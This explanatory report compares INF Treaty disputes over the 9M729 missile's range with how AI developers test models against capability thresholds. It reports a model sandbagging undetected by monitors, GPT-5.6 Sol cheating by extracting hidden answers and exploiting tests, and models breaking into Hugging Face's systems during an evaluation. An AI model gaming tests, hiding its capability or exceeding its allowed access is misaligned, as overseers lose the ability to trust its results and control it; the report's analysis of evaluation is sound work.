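Podvig was asking for very little. Calling Matveevskiy's statement false would have told Moscow almost nothing new, because the United States had already said publicly that the long flights took place and, according to the Congressional Research Service, had given Russia the coordinates of the tests. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. That concern justifies withholding radar tracks or intercepted signals, but not a yes-or-no answer.

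A direct answer would have made clear exactly what the two governments disagreed about. It would not have proved the American case, since the public would still have had to decide which government to believe.

### Estimates from outside

Analysts could estimate the missile's range without knowing where Russia had tested it. In 2015 Lewis did so through a series of inferences that he labelled speculation. The 9M728 looks the same in important respects as the 3M14E, an export version of the Kalibr. The 3M14E has a range of about 300 km, while Russian officials put the full Kalibr's range at 2,000 to 2,500 km. If the 9M728 was likewise a reduced-range version of the 9M729, then the 9M729 and the full Kalibr were probably similar missiles with similar ranges.

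Hoffmann's estimate, published in August 2025, starts from the missile's size. He takes 6.2 metres as the length of the 9M728 and adds the 53 cm by which Russia says the 9M729 is longer, which matches a drawing that the Russian state outlet Sputnik published in 2019. He then works out how much of the body could hold fuel, allowing for the wings and other equipment, and assumes the missile has the same engine as the Kalibr family.

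| Step | Hoffmann's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fuel volume | 433 litres |
| Fuel mass, at 0.94 kg per litre | 407 kg |
| Fuel burned per hour at full thrust | 314 kg |
| Fuel burned per hour at 60% thrust | 188 kg |
| Flying time at 60% thrust | 2.16 hours |
| Distance at 800 km per hour | 1,728 km |

Most of these assumptions could be badly wrong and the missile would still exceed the limit. If it needed full thrust throughout the flight to maintain 800 km per hour, it would still fly about 1,040 km. If it also burned a lighter fuel, at 0.8 kg per litre, it would fly about 880 km. Tank size matters most. With Hoffmann's other figures unchanged, the missile's range would fall below 500 km only if its tank held less than about 125 litres, or 29% of the available space.

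Hoffmann calls such a tank "comically small" and says Russia presented one in 2019 without supporting evidence. But the idea is not absurd. Lewis thought the 300 km export missile might look identical to the full-range Kalibr from outside, and that its makers might have cut its range by fitting a smaller tank. The INF Treaty gave Russia a reason to do the same with a ground-launched missile.

The calculation also suggests that the older 9M728 may have broken the limit, which Hoffmann accepts. Even if the extra 53 cm of the 9M729 held nothing but fuel, it would add only about 400 km of range, which leaves the 9M728 with roughly 1,300 km. Yet the State Department, in its compliance report for 2018, distinguished the illegal missile from the 9M728, which it called the R-500. Hoffmann thinks the 9M728 avoided controversy because Russia never tested it beyond 500 km.

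Test distances should not have mattered for a cruise missile, because the treaty counted how far it could fly. If Hoffmann is right about both missiles, the United States in practice accused Russia only over the one it had seen fly too far. An accuser needs evidence that will persuade its allies, and an observed flight is easier to defend than an estimate of fuel tank size.

Other analysts have published higher figures. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* lists a range of 2,500 km, and Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies puts it above 2,000 km, according to The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025). Lewis and Hoffmann both base their estimates on the Kalibr family, so the estimates support each other less than they seem to, and both could be wrong if the 9M729 is less like a Kalibr than they think.

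The treaty doesn't define "standard design mode", but that can't explain a disagreement this large. Multiplying Russia's 480 km by 1.74, Lewis and Postol's ratio for the Tomahawk, gives about 835 km, less than half of Hoffmann's figure.

### How the dispute ended the treaty

The American government kept most of its evidence secret and for years did not publicly identify the missile. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider, 2026) reprints a February 2014 essay in which Schneider wrote that the illegal missile was "almost certainly" the R-500. He had some reasonable evidence, including Russian newspaper reports that credited the R-500 with two to six times the permitted range. He also asked why the Iskander system needed a subsonic cruise missile when it already had a much faster ballistic one, and concluded that the cruise missile's biggest potential advantage was longer range. The State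 Department later said that the illegal missile was not the R-500.

Russian officials had more information than the public did. The United States gave them the names of the companies involved, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the missile's test history. According to Hoffmann, the two governments discussed the missile more than 30 times. The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met over the accusations in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress. It had no equivalent of the UN expert panel on Iraq's missiles, whose findings both sides might take seriously.

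Russia also complained about American weapons, arguing that the launchers at US missile defence sites in Europe could fire Tomahawks, which American officials denied. Russian diplomats proposed a trade in Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the limit, and the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles.

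The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. They had some reason to distrust the offer, because Russia could have brought a specially prepared missile with a small tank. A better test would have let American inspectors choose a missile from a deployed battalion and measure its tank. The Congressional Research Service's account does not mention either side proposing this.

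By then Donald Trump had announced, on 20 October 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", but that tolerating it could erode other arms control agreements. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave formal notice and both countries suspended their participation. The treaty ended six months later, on 2 August.

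Russia then declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of this range, although Western governments said it had already deployed some. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes Vladimir Putin's October 2020 offer of mutual inspections to verify that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania. Inspectors could have checked that without establishing the missile's range. Podvig told The Moscow Times (2025) that the war in Ukraine might have been averted if Washington had engaged seriously with the proposal, which is a large claim for an offer about one class of missile. In the same article, the analyst Dara Massicot argued that the treaty collapsed because of the 9M729 and that Russia was now shifting the blame to the West.

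### The missile in combat

Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. A senior Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since 21 August and two in 2022. A military source said that a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 km.

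Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office repeated the distance in a written statement in November, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (2026). The figure still depends on Ukrainian officials, who have an obvious interest in the matter. The wreckage supports a lower figure that doesn't depend on their tracking data. Reuters reviewed images of fragments marked 9M729 from Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile launched from Russia must have exceeded the old limit to land there. That would not follow if the launcher had been in Belarus, whose border is much closer, but neither report suggests that it was.

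In February 2026, Ukrainian law enforcement sources gave Reuters ten images of missile fragments that they said came from four regions of western Ukraine. Lewis said the images appeared to show the 9M729, and analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that they did. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, though one of its reporters saw a stamped fragment in person. One source also reported at least four more launches on 17 February. Russia's Defence Ministry did not respond to questions.

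A flight of 1,200 km is two and a half times the range that Russia had claimed, and differences in height and speed probably can't account for it. If the missile's standard design mode was low flight, but it flew this whole route at its most economical height, its low-level range would be below 500 km only if the altitude had multiplied its range by more than 2.4. Lewis and Postol's multiplier for the Tomahawk was well below that, at 1.74, although SIPRI thought that some cruise missiles could triple their range. Russia would also have had good reason to keep the missile low for much of the way to evade Ukrainian air defences.

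It is harder to rule out a change to the missile itself. Novator could have fitted a larger fuel tank in the six years after the treaty ended. One of the fragments bears the serial number 0274, but the reports give no date of manufacture. The Arms Control Association reports that a US ballistic missile, the Precision Strike Missile, also exceeded the old limit. It had a design maximum of 499 km but flew farther in a 2021 test.

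Even so, the combat flights make the American claim about the missile's range much more likely. The 9M729 has kept its designation, and Hoffmann's calculation suggests that a missile of the size Russia described in 2019 had ample room for the fuel. It seems unlikely that Russia built an airframe that large, filled less than a third of that space, and used the rest only after the treaty ended.

William Alberque, an arms control specialist at the Pacific Forum, said the reports from Ukraine proved that the United States had been right all along, and hoped that the experts who had undercut its claims would apologise. He has a strong case on range. But Podvig's complaint was about the tests, and the wreckage in Ukraine can't show what Russia launched from the fixed pad at Kapustin Yar before 2015. The public still has to rely on Coats's statement and Matveevskiy's denial for that.

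## How current AI rules count a model's capability

AI companies write their own capability thresholds and decide when a model has reached one. They can also learn more than outsiders about what their models can do, much as only Russia could open a 9M729 missile and measure its fuel tank. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, define their thresholds by what a model can do or could help someone do. As written, these are achievable-range rules, but the companies apply them using tests, which may not show everything a model can do.

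The wording of company frameworks also matters outside the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research centre, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it still bases its definition of the most serious risks on its own framework.

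### Thresholds that specify a user

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

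The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. The table lists three of them and two of OpenAI's.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat, with meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 gave |
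| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Nobody, beyond setting a goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack |
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
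| Anthropic, automated research | Anthropic itself | Replacing its whole research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress |

How much a model helps depends on who is using it, as a missile's range depends on its payload. A novice can learn a lot from answers that an expert already knows. The companies therefore specify the user, much as the MTCR specifies a 500 kg payload for Category I. "Basic technical background" is far less precise than a weight, so two testers could recruit very different novices.

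OpenAI also compares each model with tools from a fixed date. If it compared each model with the previous year's instead, every new model might add only a little help, and none would reach the threshold even as the total help grew.

Anthropic's models reach its threshold for automated research only if they can replace the research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5" of competitive. The cost limit helps because a model's results can keep improving as testers spend more.

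Anthropic would also count the same threshold as crossed based on results, if AI progress doubled in speed compared with earlier trends and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would be without them. A slowdown in other inputs could therefore hide a large contribution from the tools. Anthropic excludes steady progress because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and it concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

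### How hard OpenAI's testers must try

OpenAI designs its tests to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that rarely refuses a request on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), testers should also consider training it further, because outsiders could do the same.

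The instruction on refusals closely matches the MTCR's practice of ignoring operational restrictions, such as the reach of a drone's radio link. A model may be able to carry out an attack that it has been trained to refuse. OpenAI counts that ability, then considers separately whether its safeguards are strong enough for release.

The MTCR counts the longest flight the design allows, even if nobody would attempt it, whereas OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve. OpenAI's standard is closer to the INF Treaty's "standard design mode" for cruise missiles, and neither of these specifies exact conditions. OpenAI sets no minimum number of attempts, hours of work or computing budget, so two teams could follow its instructions and report quite different scores.

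OpenAI treats the result of any round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capability, and says that it watches for new elicitation techniques and repeats tests as needed. A model could therefore cross a threshold months after release because somebody has written a better scaffold, whereas a missile's range doesn't grow unless someone alters the missile.

Sandbagging makes the lower bound less informative. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or by using a cautious upper estimate based on results where the model didn't hold back. Both options depend on recognising when a model has held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. This shows that Astra could sandbag on instruction, but doesn't show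 that it did so in its other tests.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A score above a threshold suggests that the model may have reached the capability level, but doesn't prove it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can order further work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. The company's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, by contrast, a single long flight was enough to establish a missile's range, and neither government had to make a judgment.

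### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed numbers

Anthropic once specified how much compute to use for elicitation. Its 2023 policy set the amount at 1%, along with a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. If that meant 1% of training compute, testers of a model trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations would have had 10^23 to use. An auditor could use computing records to check how much compute the testers used, but not whether they used it well.

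Anthropic removed both numbers in October 2024, explaining that specific methods could become outdated and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer with confidence. It replaced them with instructions to match the effort expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research might improve a model's results. The same revision replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which helps when tests can miss something, but it also let Anthropic decide whether it had met that burden.

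Anthropic's policy changed again in February 2026, when the company rewrote it completely. The current version does not require a specific amount of elicitation. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate risks, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

One of its thresholds applies once AI systems have enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It doesn't require proof that a system would do this, or even that it has succeeded in a test. A missile rule written this way would cover any missile that might be able to fly 500 km.

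Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, can also request a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements. Unless the trust requests a review, one is required only if Anthropic itself concludes that its model has crossed the threshold.

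The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed as well. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delaying development as needed when it has a significant lead or when its competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match.

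Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The American government made a similar argument about foreign competitors when it eased its controls on large drones. Both kept the threshold in the text but weakened its consequences, so a better measure of capability would have less effect on what happens next.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

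On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model to detect dangerous actions.

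Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find after testing that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or order a deeper investigation. The framework doesn't list "cannot rule out" as an outcome. In effect, OpenAI chose further investigation and added precautions while it continued. Hans Blix did something similar in January 2003, when he asked Iraq to stop flying two missiles until experts had assessed them. Unlike Blix, though, OpenAI was judging its own product.

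OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused under these precautions. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Those delays were also a response to an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

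On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During the new test, Astra found and used two previously undisclosed flaws.

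Experts then directed Astra at better-protected software. It broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

A successful attack can prove that a model has an ability, just as a 600 km flight proves that a missile can go 600 km. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a better scaffold or another attempt might succeed. OpenAI could therefore justify its August decision with suggestive results, but it needed demonstrations to support the September finding.

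Even so, the finding goes further than the demonstrations. Under one version of the Critical threshold, a model must be able to exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The announcement describes successes against one browser and one operating system, as well as the V8 test, and doesn't specify how much the experts helped. OpenAI seems to have inferred that Astra could do the same to many other systems, which is reasonable given such strong results but is still a judgment about achievable performance.

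The first announcement also left OpenAI's obligations unclear. Under the 2025 framework, the company should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The text doesn't specify whether this applies when OpenAI merely cannot rule out that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls, so the practical effect of the August classification depended on decisions the company made at the time.

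OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. The company had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's highest threshold requires the company to protect the model but does not prevent its release, whereas a missile that reached a threshold in the INF Treaty became illegal.

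### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI treated Astra's biological capabilities as High without claiming to have proved it. It used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and based most of the passing scores on how human experts performed. Because Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Score that suggests High capability | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
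|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changes the result of the third test, which has 60 questions, so Astra passes three of the four tests instead of two. The scores imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly and that refusals, or safe but incomplete answers, account for another 16. It needed 48 to pass, so it would have passed if it knew the answers to ten of those 16. On the other 44 questions, it was right 86% of the time. At that rate, it would have answered about 52 of the 60 correctly, although the questions it refused may have been harder.

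OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on the effect of refusals. Better prompts or more attempts might still improve the answers that Astra got wrong, which is why the system card also describes the test results as a lower bound on potential capabilities.

OpenAI was less cautious about the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the passing mark on all four current tests for that level, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a passing score of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledged that setting a passing score was difficult for three of the tests, and it based its preliminary figures partly on a survey of 14 experts.

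If scores are lower bounds, a low score cannot prove that a model is below a threshold, just as short test flights could not prove that the 9M729 missile complied with the INF Treaty. But a company that required proof would have to classify every model as Critical. OpenAI must therefore decide how much doubt to accept, and neither the framework nor the Astra announcements set a standard for this.

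### Treaties that would limit computation

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the computation used to train a model. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps computers perform. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

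Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they suggest a low limit, below the amount used for some existing models. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

Inspectors could apply this limit before a model exists by tracking the specialised chips that large-scale training requires. Under the proposal, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would not have to choose a scaffold or decide how many attempts to allow, and a model could not lower the figure used to regulate it by sandbagging.

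If each H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, an unmonitored group with 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach the lower limit of 10^22. The chip rule would therefore make the upper limit hard to exceed but do much less to enforce the lower one.

A limit on computation is a substitute for a limit on performance, as was the diameter limit that UN inspectors set for Iraq's missiles. The computation limit is much easier to get around, because better training methods let AI developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

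Anthropic's policy includes an example in which training methods become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP limit two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is well above the training compute of either existing model that Scher and colleagues mention. They expect this problem, and their proposed agreement would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have to judge which research is covered, relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and this is much harder than counting chips.

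Other writers have drawn different lessons from arms control. Baker (2023) considers how governments could check compliance, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how an agreement might end. Finke assumes a limit on training computation that governments would raise in stages as the risks declined. He recommends setting up a new organisation at the outset to specify the conditions for raising the limit once a fixed period had passed. He also suggests letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, partly because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time.

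Finke surveys agreements including START I, the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not the INF Treaty or the MTCR. He focuses on their provisions for termination and withdrawal, so he does not draw on START I's methods of counting warheads or the later dispute over which tests showed a capability banned by the ABM Treaty.

Finke faces a similar choice between measures. A condition for raising the limit should reflect the real level of risk, and all parties should be able to tell when it has been met. He finds that these aims generally conflict, and he puts accuracy ahead of ease of verification. He considers a council of experts as one option, but warns that governments may disagree with its view of the risks or resent losing control of the decision. The experts who assessed the Al Samoud 2 had a much narrower task, since the Security Council had already set the limit.

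## How much AI test results change with the effort put into testing

On 3 September 2026, as OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model was the same in both tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and controls what it remembers.

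### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

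| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so a tester could not have found the higher score just by spending more with the Standard harness.

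OpenAI had met the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra five weeks later support OpenAI's explanation.

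ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms. For a capability threshold, the adapter score is probably the better guide, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and its customers can get that performance. Comparing an adapter score with a Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%.

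Few changes of scaffold have a large effect, and the effect can differ between models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 28 points on the harder questions.

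The 28-point figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results for Opus were the opposite.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found almost no effect in a similar comparison. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR resampled its data to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples,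 and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%.

These results are consistent if a scaffold matters most when it deprives the model of something it needs. ARC's Standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning, and fixing that had a large effect. METR's scaffolds were already adequate, so a more elaborate one had little to improve. A tester can't easily tell from a low score whether the scaffold is holding the model back, and OpenAI had to read through Sol's attempts to find out.

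### When a model cheats in the test

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly even though the model, the scaffold and the test runs stayed the same. In June, METR (2026) reported that Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its simple loop scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it submitted interim work containing an exploit that revealed information about the hidden tests.

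| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. When a run ends in cheating, METR can't tell whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may give too low a figure. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

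How to score a model that cheats on a test also depends on what the threshold is for. Stealing the answer is no evidence of skill at software engineering, but breaking into a test's hidden files is a small demonstration of hacking ability, so recording it as a failure would make no sense for a hacking threshold.

### Larger token budgets

Testers also decide how much computing a model may use on each task, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied the effect of this limit most closely for hacking tasks.

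In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from tests with far larger token budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Older models gained much less and levelled off early.

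AISI gives the example of a model that might solve 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings in tokens. If that continued, the model would reach 50% after another 3.7 doublings, at about 650 million tokens per attempt. AISI's most expensive runs at the 50-million limit cost less than $60, so an attempt of that length would cost less than $800 at the same price per token. Testers would find that expensive across hundreds of tasks, but a criminal group with one target could easily afford it.

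The effect is just as clear on longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into completely. Letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running them. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

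A low token limit systematically understates a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's hacking tests, the task length at which the best current models succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The newest models gained most, so estimated progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the larger budget.

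AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some purposes. It explained in May that, without a limit, the latest models solved so many of its short hacking tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI calculate one and compare models over time, but the resulting figures are for models that testers have deliberately restricted.

### Where more effort stops helping

Larger budgets don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with five runs per task per condition. They raised each budget well above its usual level. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded.

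| Benchmark | Usual budget and raised budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
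| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |

For software engineering, the usual budget already captured nearly all of the gain. METR found much the same in its February comparison, where giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. The FrontierMath result is the least reliable in the table because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

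On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a single run with more than 600 times that amount added almost nothing. But splitting the budget into ten separate attempts raised the success rate by 28 points, so levelling off in one long run did not mean that the models had reached their limit. The newest models showed the opposite pattern on FrontierMath, where three of them did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

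However, the HealthBench gain may not be much use to a patient. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench.

### Fifty tries at a 5% chance

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. The 50 attempts would cost $500 at AISI's average of $10 per run.

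Repeated attempts only help a user who can recognise success, as a hacker usually can. If the user can't tell good attempts from bad ones and has to pick one at random, the chance of getting a good one is still 5%. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much recognition helps by telling models, in half of their runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it.

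A 5% average success rate across many tasks doesn't mean that 50 attempts at each would solve 92% of them, because the model may be unable to solve some tasks, like the imaginary Model B. If half the tasks were impossible for the model and it had a 10% chance on each attempt at the rest, 50 attempts at each would solve about half. Testers can detect this only by running each task many times and checking each task's results separately.

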